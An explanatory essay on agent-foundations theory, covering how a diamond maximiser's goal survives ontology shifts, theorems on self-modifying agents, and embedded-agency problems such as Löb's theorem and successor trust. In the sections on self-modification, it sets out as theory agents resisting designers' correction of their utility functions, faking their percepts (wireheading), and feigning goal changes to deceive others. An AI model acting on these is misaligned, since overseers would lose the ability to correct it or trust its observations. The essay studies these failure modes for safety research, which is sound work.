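Perhaps the agent's concept refers to whatever natural structure explains the cases it has seen. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when such a concept can always be translated into another agent's model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must account for the whole connection between the observations, so that someone who knows its value can learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁. Alice wants a guarantee that, whichever such variable Bob uses, its value will determine the value of hers.

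The theorem is that she has this guarantee if and only if she could work out her variable from either observation alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium is a natural latent over two distant regions of the gas. Someone could work out the temperature from either region alone and, once they knew it, would learn nothing about the details of one region by observing the other.

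The proof has two parts. If Alice can work out her variable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, then the two observations share that information. Bob's variable has to contain everything they share, so it determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so she must be able to work out her variable from either one alone. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for small errors.

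Suppose we measure the hardness of a stone at both ends, and the stone is either diamond or graphite. Either measurement is enough to identify the mineral. Suppose also that once we know the mineral, knowing one measurement doesn't help us predict the other. A physicist may explain the measurements with a theory of protons and electrons. As long as her theory predicts the same measurements, it must still determine whether the stone is diamond, even if it makes new predictions about everything else. This gives an agent a principled reason to keep counting ordinary diamond as diamond after it learns nuclear physics.

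The theorem also applies to carbon-14 diamond, but the classification depends on what we measure. If we measure only hardness, and carbon-14 diamond is as hard as ordinary diamond, it counts as diamond. If we also measure radioactivity, and both ends of each stone have the same mixture of isotopes, then the natural latent includes that mixture as well as the mineral. The agent can then track both, but the theorem doesn't determine whether it should value the mineral alone or a particular isotope.

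Some pairs of observations have no natural latent, but Wentworth and Lorell argue that concepts tend to converge in practice. Babies learn words from only a few examples, which suggests they have already identified most of the things a word might mean, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This is evidence that many ordinary concepts can survive a change of model, but an agent's goal might depend on a concept that cannot survive it.

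### A rule of translation fixed in advance

Before a crisis occurs, designers could specify how the agent's utility function applies to every ontology it might adopt. De Blanc suggests that programmers could write a utility function for one ontology and have a program translate it to a family of others before they turn the agent on. Learning would then never change the goal, because the utility function would already cover whatever the agent might learn.

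The designers might not notice everything their rule implies. Hibbard's agent would search whatever model it learned for something that matched a description of diamond, and it could repeat the search whenever the model changed. Arbital's example of such a description is things that consist of six parts of one kind, six of another and six of a third, each bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. Taken literally, this requires six protons, six neutrons and six electrons, so it excludes carbon-14, whether or not its author intended that.

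The rule must also work for the new ontology. For ontologies that describe things by lists of numbers, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a "linear ontology translation" as a linear function that recovers one ontology's numbers from the other's. A given pair of ontologies may have no such function.

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, propose a rule for a very wide range of ontologies. They decide against adding to each physical theory a map from its states to the ontology in which the agent's values make sense, partly because this would make some absurd theories too simple. If a theory already contains a map that identifies paperclips, adding a law that a constant of nature doubles whenever all the paperclips are red makes the theory only slightly more complex. An agent that prefers simple theories would then have to take this law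 seriously.

They instead give the agent preferences about computations. A mathematical operation called the "bridge transform" derives which computations the universe runs from each of the agent's theories, even if those theories describe the physical world in completely different ways. To define the diamond maximiser, designers would choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a meaning and write a program that simulates a world governed by it. A history of this simulated world counts as real if the universe runs the computations that generate it, and the agent's utility depends on the best real history.

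According to Kosoy and Appel, no single theory is the right one for defining diamond. A chemical definition and a quantum-mechanical one might be equivalent in our universe but differ in others, so the choice between them is a matter of definition. They haven't worked out what to do if the theory involves chance. Their approach also implies that the agent can never prefer the universe to carry out fewer computations. They find this consequence, the monotonicity principle, strange. It makes the destruction of everything the worst possible outcome, although people can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing. They suggest that humans may not be agents of this kind, or that something may be wrong with their theory.

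This problem may not matter to a diamond maximiser, for which no outcome is worse than a world without diamond. But if the agent values computations, an exact enough computer simulation of diamond would seem to satisfy it as well as real diamond would. Its goal would then be fixed, but different from the one Yudkowsky described.

### Could anyone supply the function?

Another objection is that people couldn't write a utility function for arbitrary states of the world, so an agent would have to learn one. An agent that plans ahead must assign a utility to every future it imagines. If the function depends on sensory input, the agent may get no credit for diamond it isn't looking at, and a new camera could make the function useless. If the function depends on the agent's estimate of the world, the designers need to understand how the agent will represent the world after years of learning. These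 problems don't arise in chess, because the possible positions and the conditions for winning never change.

A learned utility function can change with further experience, so an agent that relied on one wouldn't have a goal fixed by its design. In unfamiliar situations, it might not have much of a goal. A planner looks for the futures with the highest estimated utility, and these may be the ones where the estimate is most mistaken. The designers could stop the function from learning, but it might then become useless when the agent's model changed. This argument is about what people can build and isn't a proof, so an agent with a suitable built-in function may still be possible in principle.

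One commenter on Arbital's article sees learning as the solution. The process that taught the agent what "programmer" refers to can teach it again under a new theory of physics, or the agent's beliefs about the word's meaning may adjust as its physics improves. The commenter thinks the diamond example makes the problem look harder by tempting people to define the goal directly within a model, though getting agents to care about the world is still a real problem. A learning process would give the agent some answer about carbon-14, but two equally good processes might give different answers.

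### Underdetermined goals and definite behaviour

Imagine two copies of the agent that knows only about atoms, on different planets, each revising its concepts in a way that depends on the order of its discoveries. One learns about nuclei by studying chemical bonds and decides that any nucleus with six protons is carbon. The other learns about them by weighing atoms and decides that only carbon-12 is carbon. If they meet, they may compete over the same material, even though they started with the same utility function.

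On one reading, this shows that neither agent ever had a fixed goal. Their original utility function didn't settle whether carbon-14 counts, so each agent acquired a new preference. If a fixed goal is a single utility function over all the histories that an agent might come to consider, the original function was too incomplete to be one. We could instead define each agent's goal to include its rule for revising its concepts. Each goal would then stay fixed, but the two agents would have had different goals from the start, even though they agreed about every history that either could describe.

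On the other reading, both agents are still trying in good faith to make diamond, and their behaviour is well defined. In ordinary diamond, about one atom in a hundred is carbon-13. Even if only carbon-12 counts, about 0.99⁵, or 95 per cent, of the atoms are carbon-12 atoms with four carbon-12 neighbours. Both agents would therefore value ordinary diamond highly, though one might also want to purify it. An agent that noticed the ambiguity could make only carbon-12 diamond, which counts on either definition. It could also ask its programmers, but as Arbital points out, it might need to work out what a programmer is in its new ontology.

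People's goals can survive similar changes. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who loses her faith but keeps helping the poor, with common decency as her reason instead of scripture. We would naturally say she has kept this goal, because there are still poor people and she still helps them. If her goal had been to please God, she would have had no obvious way to continue. Some philosophers would deny that an agent's goals can be separated from its beliefs at all.

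An agent whose goal drifts still does something definite at every moment, so definite behaviour doesn't show that a goal has stayed the same. The argument that it has stayed the same is that the old and new goals largely agree about the things that exist. This agreement is less reassuring for a maximiser, because it will make whichever thing that fits its definition it can produce most of. If carbon-14 diamond were somehow much easier to make, two agents that agreed about nearly every existing diamond, but not about whether carbon-14 counts, could fill the universe with different materials.

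## Would an agent keep its goal if it could change itself?

An agent that can rewrite its own program could replace its utility function, even if its model of the world stayed the same. Several theorists have argued that a rational agent would choose not to.

### The argument for keeping a goal

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* illustrates the idea with Gandhi, who is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want anyone to be killed, and he knows that if he wanted to kill people, he probably would.

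The argument has four premises:

1. The agent can predict how changing its goal would change its later actions.
2. If it adopts a different goal, its later actions will do less for its present goal.
3. It judges every option, including changes to itself, by its present goal.
4. It chooses the option that it judges best.

So the agent will not adopt a different goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also defended this conclusion. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) call it goal integrity in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. They imagine a machine that wants paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. It still wants paperclips while it is deciding, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and will probably keep the old one.

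The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built the third premise into the design of his Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. According to Wikipedia, he concluded that the machine could rewrite its utility function only if it proved that the change was useful under its current one.

People don't always behave like Gandhi in the example. They sometimes seem happy to let their values drift, and their goals can be inconsistent or unknown even to themselves. The argument applies only when an agent's present goal is definite enough for the agent to compare a future in which it keeps that goal with one in which it doesn't.

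### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned the argument into theorems about agents like AIXI. In the paper's model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any change to itself at any time. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a change, because a policy already specifies what to do after every possible history.

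The utility function gives each step a number between 0 and 1, based on the world actions and percepts so far. The agent discounts later steps by a constant factor γ, so the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues then define three agents:

- The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- The ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its actions as if its present policy would always choose them.
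- The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts the actions that its future policies will really choose.

Suppose γ is 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10. The agent's utility is 0.5 at every step in which its furnace makes diamond and 0 at every other step. It can replace this utility function with one that gives 1 to everything. It would then have no reason to tend the furnace, and we can suppose it would let the furnace go out after the current step.

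| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that gives 1 to everything is always optimal. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, which could make it hard to stop. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify it, so it may damage itself by accident. Designers who treat an agent as separate from its world will typically build an ignorant one.

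The theorem about realistic agents says that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will also choose optimal actions, by the standard of the original utility function. The proof goes step by step:

1. Suppose that the policy in use now acts optimally by the original utility function.
2. Suppose that it could select a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible percept.
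3. Keeping the first policy would do better after that percept and at least as well after every other.
4. The agent gives every percept some probability, so selecting the successor has a lower expected utility.
5. An optimal policy therefore won't select it. The next policy is optimal too, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its program to run faster. Its later policies may also contain instructions that would be bad in situations that never arise.

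The theorem requires the agent to predict how changing itself will affect its later actions, judge the future by its current utility function, and start with an exactly optimal policy. It also assumes "modification-independence", which means that self-modifications affect the agent's utility and the percepts it expects only through the actions they lead to.

Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology, because these agents are defined as maximising the original utility function while predicting their own behaviour correctly. The results for the other two agents are more informative, because each fails one of the premises. The ignorant agent doesn't predict its own behaviour correctly, and the hedonistic agent doesn't judge by its present goal. Both are possible designs that maximise something, so being able to maximise isn't enough to protect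 a goal.

Hibbard had proved an earlier version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). According to Everitt and colleagues, he showed that at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification, whereas they show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent avoids harmful self-modification. The difference matters when options are equally good. Hibbard assumed that the agent modifies itself only if it strictly gains by doing so, and under that assumption his result holds even for the ignorant agent. Without it, an ignorant agent could wreck its own program if that option were tied for best.

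A realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. If they meant its first utility function to change as it learned about human values, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn them. It may even stop exploring its environment if they made it explore more than its expected utility justifies.

### Keeping the function but faking the evidence

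The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the percepts it takes as input. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that would set its utility to 1 for ever. A realistic agent won't use the command, because it would then win fewer games. But the theorem doesn't rule out the agent reprogramming the chessboard to report wins that never happened, which is the same problem as Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

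Defining utility by the state of the world doesn't necessarily solve this. In a companion paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter point out that the state of the world can include whatever the agent has done to its own percepts. A utility function on states can therefore reward the agent for setting its reward signal to 1. They took this as an objection to Hibbard's claim that his agents would not delude themselves. Hibbard argued privately that his utility functions were different in spirit from the ones they defined.

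In Hibbard's example, the agent has a reason not to fake its observations only while it needs them to guess accurately. *Model-based Utility Functions* describes an environment that usually repeats a cycle of seven configurations, with a 1 per cent chance of a disturbance at each step. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses a variable that it can't observe directly. If it faked its observations, it would lose track of the cycle and guess less accurately, so it doesn't. In an environment without chance, the agent would no longer need observations once it had learned an accurate model. It would then have no reason to avoid fake observations, though it would still have no reason to prefer them.

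An agent could therefore preserve its utility function perfectly and still fill its camera with pictures of diamond.

### Preferences measured from today

An agent that judges the future by its current utility function will keep its goal only if that function ranks histories the same way every day. Suppose an agent can have 10 units of something on day t or 15 units on day t + 1. It uses a form of hyperbolic discounting, dividing each amount by one plus the number of days it has to wait.

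| Days until day t | Value of 10 units | Value of 15 units | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10/11, or about 0.91 | 15/12 = 1.25 | 15 units |
| 1 | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 | None |
| 0 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 | 10 units |

Ten days before day t, the agent plans to wait for the larger amount, but when day t arrives, it takes the smaller one. It has learned nothing new, and nobody has altered its program. The economist Robert Strotz analysed such reversals in the 1950s and noted that someone who foresees one may try to restrict their own later choices.

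Exponential discounting, which multiplies value by γ for each day of delay, doesn't cause such reversals. When day t is d days away, the agent compares 10γ^d with 15γ^(d+1), and dividing both by γ^d leaves 10 and 15γ. The agent therefore always prefers to wait if γ is above 2/3, and never does if γ is below 2/3. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) state in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that exponential discounting is the only kind that applies the same rule at all times and gives consistent preferences over time.

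But an agent with hyperbolic weights can have a fixed goal if it always counts delays from the same date. Suppose it counts them from day 0 and the amounts are available on days 10 and 11. On day 10, it still compares 10/11 with 15/12, so it waits. This agent has one utility function over histories for its whole life. The agent that counts from today also follows an unchanging rule, but its goal changes because the rule gives the same history a different utility on different days.

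On day 0, the agent that counts delays from today can predict that it will take the 10 units on day 10. By its day-0 preferences, that choice is worth 0.91, which is 0.34 less than the 1.25 it would get from the alternative. The argument for goal preservation therefore implies that the agent would, if it could, rewrite itself to count delays from day 0 permanently. An agent that made this kind of change on day 5 would count from day 5 instead, and so would end up with a different utility function. An agent that judges by its present preferences thus protects whatever ranking it has when it decides, and may have to change itself to do so.

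### Small mistakes can add up

A real agent is unlikely to choose optimally every time. Tětek and colleagues kept the model of self-modification but relaxed the assumption of optimal choice. They studied an "ε-optimizer", whose choices have an expected total utility at most ε below the best possible.

An ε-optimizer that can't modify itself stays within ε of the best choice at every step. An agent that can modify itself is sure to do so only at the first step, because a different policy may be in charge later. At step t, its expected loss from then on can be as large as

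min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The first term comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step t is worth γ^(t−1) × δ when discounted to the first step. The first policy allows a discounted loss of up to ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). The second term is the most utility that can be lost.

Suppose that γ is 0.9, ε is 0.1, and utility is now 1 at every step in which the furnace runs. The highest possible total is 10, so the agent starts within 1 per cent of the best possible performance. The limit on its loss grows as follows:

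| Step | Largest expected loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit. In their example, each policy selects a slightly different successor, and the agent runs the furnace for 44 steps and then leaves it off for ever. Measured from the first step, the loss is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted 0.1, but measured from step 45, it is everything the agent could still have gained.

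Errors in the agent's knowledge don't grow in this way if it still optimises perfectly. If its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, whichever step we start from. If its probabilities are wrong by at most 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. The agent judges successors by a slightly mistaken standard, but it never selects one that does worse by that standard, so the mistake stays the same size.

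These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this badly. The result also depends on discounting. If the agent really cares less about later steps, it has lost only 0.1 by its own standard. The deterioration is a problem if the agent's designers care about the distant future and added discounting only to make the calculation easier. Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser doesn't discount, and values a year of diamond equally whenever it occurs. Tětek and colleagues leave agents with a finite lifetime and no discounting to future work. Their reasoning suggests that such an agent's expected loss would never exceed ε, because a later loss would count in full at the first step.

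This is a counterexample to the premise that the agent chooses the option it judges best, not to the claim that an agent which did so would keep its goal. It shows that an agent that chooses almost perfectly may still not preserve its goal almost perfectly, and we can't expect a real machine to do better than choose almost perfectly.

### Changing a goal because others can see it

Omohundro himself listed exceptions to the drive. An agent might change its utility function if it has preferences about the function's form, if storing the function takes a lot of resources, or if the change would improve how others treat it. Miller and colleagues develop the last exception, arguing that an agent will usually change its goal only if three things are true: it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will interact with it, and those agents can at least partly observe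 its utility function.

One of their examples is a promise to a woman called Alice. Suppose Alice owns a mine, and the diamond maximiser can make 10 tonnes of diamond with her help but only 4 without it. It promises her a reward that would use enough material for 3 tonnes. Once she has helped, keeping the promise would leave it with 7 tonnes and breaking it would leave it with 10, so it would break the promise. Alice foresees this and refuses to help, so the agent makes only 4 tonnes.

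Now suppose the agent visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 5 tonnes. Keeping the promise is then worth 7 and breaking it is worth 5. Alice can see that the agent will pay her, so she helps. The agent makes 7 tonnes instead of 4, so the change was worthwhile even by its old utility function.

Miller and colleagues argue that changing its utility function helps the agent produce the diamond, because Alice responds to the change. If the agent kept the old function, it would have no reason to pay her afterwards, and she would know this. This is their answer to the objection that the agent could keep its promises without changing its goal if keeping them produced more diamond.

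An agent might also change its preferences to influence how other agents treat it. If two agents have to divide $100 and will get nothing unless they agree, an agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other agent is of the same kind. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could visibly make itself detest green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would increase the number of paperclips.

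These cases violate modification-independence, because Alice's decision is a percept that depends on how the agent has modified itself, so they don't contradict the theorem about realistic agents. They are also consistent with the premise that an agent judges changes by its present goal, since the agent uses its old utility function to decide. But they refute the premise that adopting a different goal always serves the present goal less well than keeping it. That premise is plausible for an agent that is alone in its world or too powerful to need to worry about anyone else, and Miller and colleagues expect such an agent to keep its goal.

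In the model used by Everitt and colleagues, it is hard to separate an agent that has changed its goal from one that has kept its goal and adopted a policy of keeping promises, because any policy is optimal for some utility function. But the difference may matter to Alice if she can inspect how the agent reaches its decisions. An agent that still ranks outcomes by diamond alone has a reason to look for a way out of its promise that an agent with the new utility function lacks. Miller and colleagues also mention that the outcome may depend on which decision theory a rational agent would follow, a question they set aside.

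A series of such changes could reverse the original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each giving equal weight to both products. They meet a more powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their current utility functions, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips, so they agree. The agent that once wanted only paperclips now wants there to be none, although each change looked like an improvement at the time.

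The agent could protect itself by adding a clause to its new utility function that forbids further changes that are worse by the standard of its original function. But its ally will trust it less if this clause makes its concern for thumbtacks easy to remove. The agent would do even better if it could pretend to change, or secretly arrange to change back later, so other agents will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

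Competition could push this much further. If many agents with the same technology compete for scarce resources, and falling slightly behind means death, each may have to give up nearly all of its original goal to win over the others. Miller and colleagues think the survivors might all end up with almost the same utility function, though they stress that this is only a possibility. The agents might agree to limit how much of their goals they sacrifice, or different utility functions might succeed in different places.

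The argument for goal preservation is therefore sound for agents that meet its premises, but it doesn't show that any intelligent agent will keep its goal. It also covers only changes that the agent chooses. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, which changes its policy regardless of its preferences. Even for chosen changes, their model assumes that the agent knows how each modification will affect its later behaviour. To know this, the agent needs a way to establish that a successor at least as complicated as itself will pursue the same goal.

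## What changes when the agent is part of the world it acts on?

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on, so even the computer it uses to predict a successor's behaviour obeys the same physics as everything else. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy acts in the real world, which contains her. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but nobody has an equally clear theory of agents like Emmy.

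### What the Cartesian model leaves out

Suppose the diamond maximiser is an agent like Alexei, and it discovers that the casing of the computer it runs on is full of carbon. Its model treats actions as coming from outside the world, so nothing that happens to the computer can stop it from acting. It may therefore turn the computer into diamond and expect to keep running its furnaces afterwards.

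The Cartesian model also leaves out the resources that thinking uses. Suppose the agent's computer uses as much power as a furnace that makes a tonne of diamond a day. In the ten days the agent spends designing a better furnace, that power could have made ten tonnes of diamond. The agent should take this loss into account when it decides whether to think, and making that decision uses power too.

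An embedded agent's model of the world must also be smaller than the world, because an exact model would include an exact model of the agent, which would include the model itself. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* cites an estimate that the universe can hold no more than 10^120 bits of information. A computer inside the universe can hold only part of that, whereas AIXI considers infinitely many possible worlds in full detail.

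Demski and Garrabrant divide the difficulties into four problems:

- Decision theory: how can the agent compare actions when its own choice is just another event in the world?
- Embedded world-models: how can it model a world that is larger than itself and contains it?
- Robust delegation: how can it make a more capable successor that still pursues its goal?
- Subsystem alignment: how can it keep its own parts from pursuing other goals?

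These problems overlap because an embedded agent's future self is part of its environment. Keeping its own goal is therefore much the same task as building a successor that shares it.

### The five-and-ten problem

AIXI compares actions by calculating what would follow from each. An embedded agent takes only one action, and its choice is a fact about the world that it might be able to deduce.

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it has deduced that it will take the $5, it assigns zero probability to taking the $10. To find the expected utility of taking the $10, it has to divide by that probability, so the answer is undefined.

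An agent that uses proofs can avoid dividing by zero and still make the worse choice. Suppose an agent can take a $5 or a $10 bill, and knows both its own program and the program of its world, which pays out whichever bill it takes. The agent looks for a proof that "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x is greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Contrary to what we would expect, if it searches for long enough, it will always find such a proof and take the $5.

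This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any proof system that can do basic arithmetic, which is enough for the system to make statements about its own proofs. Löb's theorem is that if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. The proof runs as follows:

1. Write a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then P is true". A standard technique in logic produces sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
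2. If S is provable, the system can also prove that S is provable, and the two together give a proof of P. So if S is provable, P is provable.
3. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if S is provable, P is true. This is exactly what S means, so we have proved S.
4. Since S is provable, it follows from S that P is true. The system can carry out all of these steps itself, so it can prove P.

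In the five-and-ten problem, let P be "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If P is provable, the agent will find a proof and take the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

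Everything the agent has proved is true. It rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would pay nothing, and that statement is true only because it rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because a longer search will find the spurious proof.

The agent could look for short proofs first. In this simple world it would quickly prove that each bill pays its face value, and then take the $10. But if a more complicated program runs the world with the same payouts, the ordinary proofs become longer, while the spurious proof hardly does.

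Giving an agent some uncertainty about its own behaviour doesn't reliably help either. Suppose an agent always takes the left-hand path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines itself damaged and expects a disaster. If it goes left for this reason, it has never assessed the right-hand path apart from the damage.

Forcing the agent to act at random occasionally would give it real evidence about each action. But a single random action can have different results from a policy of taking that action. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. A random theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent whose policy was to steal.

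*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents the problem as a dilemma for an agent that is shown a proof that it will take a certain action. If the agent goes along with such proofs, it is vulnerable to spurious ones. If it is willing to defy them, it is vulnerable to "troll bridge" problems. In these, somebody will punish the agent for acting on inconsistent reasoning, and Löb's theorem leads it to refuse a safe and valuable option.

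Demski and Garrabrant argue that "the action that maximises utility" has no clear meaning for an embedded agent without a theory of counterfactuals, meaning an account of what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. They aren't predicting that intelligent machines will get stuck on choices like taking the $10, which people make without trouble. A utility function doesn't supply a theory of counterfactuals. The diamond maximiser's function can rank any two histories, but it can't determine which history would have followed if the agent had built the other furnace. The theory would also have to cover copies. If two factories run the same program, it is unclear whether the program in one should reason as if it were choosing for both.

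### Why a proof-based agent can't approve its equal

Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor. Suppose agent A wants a vault filled with diamond, and acts only when it can prove in its proof system, T, that the action will lead to a full vault. A is considering building agent B, which thinks faster but uses the same proof system and rule.

A can't check B's actions one at a time in advance. If it could predict them all, it would have little need for B. It has to rely on a general argument:

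1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action leads to a full vault.
2. If T proves that an action leads to a full vault, it does.
3. So whatever B does will lead to a full vault.

A can act on this argument only if T can prove the second step for every action B might take. That step says that if an action provably leads to a full vault, then it does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about an action only if it can already prove that the action leads to a full vault. There should be no such proof for most actions, such as setting fire to the vault, so A can't approve B.

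This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes the general point that a proof system can't prove that its proof of a statement would be correct unless it can already prove the statement. The obstacle also applies when B is A's future self, so A can't justify leaving itself switched on by trusting its own future proofs.

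A could approve a successor with a weaker proof system if T can prove that everything the weaker system proves is true. That successor could then approve only a successor with an even weaker system. If there were eleven systems, and each could prove this only about the weaker ones, a line of agents starting with the strongest system could have at most ten successors. But an agent that wants to improve itself needs its successors to reason at least as well as it does.

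### What the partial solutions give up

One of the ways Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found around the obstacle uses a proof system that mentions an unspecified whole number, κ. Proofs in the system may assume that its theorems are true if they lower κ by one each time. A can then prove that the vault will stay full for κ days, one under its own care and κ − 1 under B's, even though both use the same system. The guarantee covers only those κ days, and neither agent can name the number.

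Making trust too easy causes a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must light a furnace at some point, and it can always prove that its successor will light it. The agent leaves the job to its successor, which reasons the same way, so no agent ever lights the furnace. According to Demski and Garrabrant, a good theory of trust has to avoid both the Löbian obstacle and this paradox.

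*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds to the logic a notion of what an agent may assert. A first agent can then accept a second agent's judgement about a particular action, but it can't declare in advance that all of the second agent's judgements will be correct. The proposed solution therefore lets the second agent think but not act. For a machine that edits itself, this could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its program. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post asking for help with this research, similarly prefers to study systems in which the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed, because it might be easier to show that they have desirable properties.

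Other solutions restrict the world or the logic. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) reports that he and Benja Fallenstein had found proof-based agents that can approve successors similar to themselves if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. He shows that networks of causes and effects with a particular structure meet this condition. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three standard assumptions about knowledge and belief, one of which is that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Most formal models of agents in philosophy, computer science and game theory use logics with these assumptions, which become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves. The paper offers two weaker logics that remain consistent.

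None of this yet amounts to a theory of maximisers. Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper only check that an action meets a condition, such as filling a vault, and don't maximise utility. The diamond maximiser, however, has to find the action that produces the most diamond.

An agent might instead trust its successor without proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses procedures that estimate quantities from arguments and may revise those estimates when given new arguments. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to stop an agent that reasons this way from trusting itself, because its conclusions are never final. This is a conjecture, and nobody has fully worked out this kind of reasoning.

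### Trust between agents that maximise expected utility

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the discussion of *seeking collaborators*, one participant had lost interest in the proof-based approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and relied on tricks that were less suspicious. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches several such results. In the paper, a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it later.

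A constant utility function isn't enough for stable optimisation. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so an ordinary maximiser would rewrite itself to pay. If it hasn't done so and the coin lands heads, paying only loses $10, so it refuses, even though its utility function hasn't changed.

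Wei Dai's updateless decision theory removes this conflict. The agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned anything, so it pays the $10. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that if the world responds only to outward behaviour, such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. For every policy with self-modification, an equally good one produces the same behaviour without it.

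They call this last condition fairness. The world with Alice, who helped the diamond maximiser only after inspecting its new utility function, is unfair in this sense. The theorem also allows an agent to modify itself when it is indifferent between doing so and staying the same.

Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in advance in a single calculation, so no version of it has to trust another. A powerful agent couldn't feasibly plan everything this way. The researchers want a theorem in which an earlier version trusts a later one because of the later one's general properties, without being able to predict what it will do.

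UDT 1.0 comes closer because it makes each decision separately, but it can fail to coordinate them. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks it will press green the other time with probability q, pressing green is worth 10q and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q). Red is better if q is below 1/3, so an agent that expects to press red can do so both times and get only $5. It would then do better to rewrite itself to choose a whole policy.

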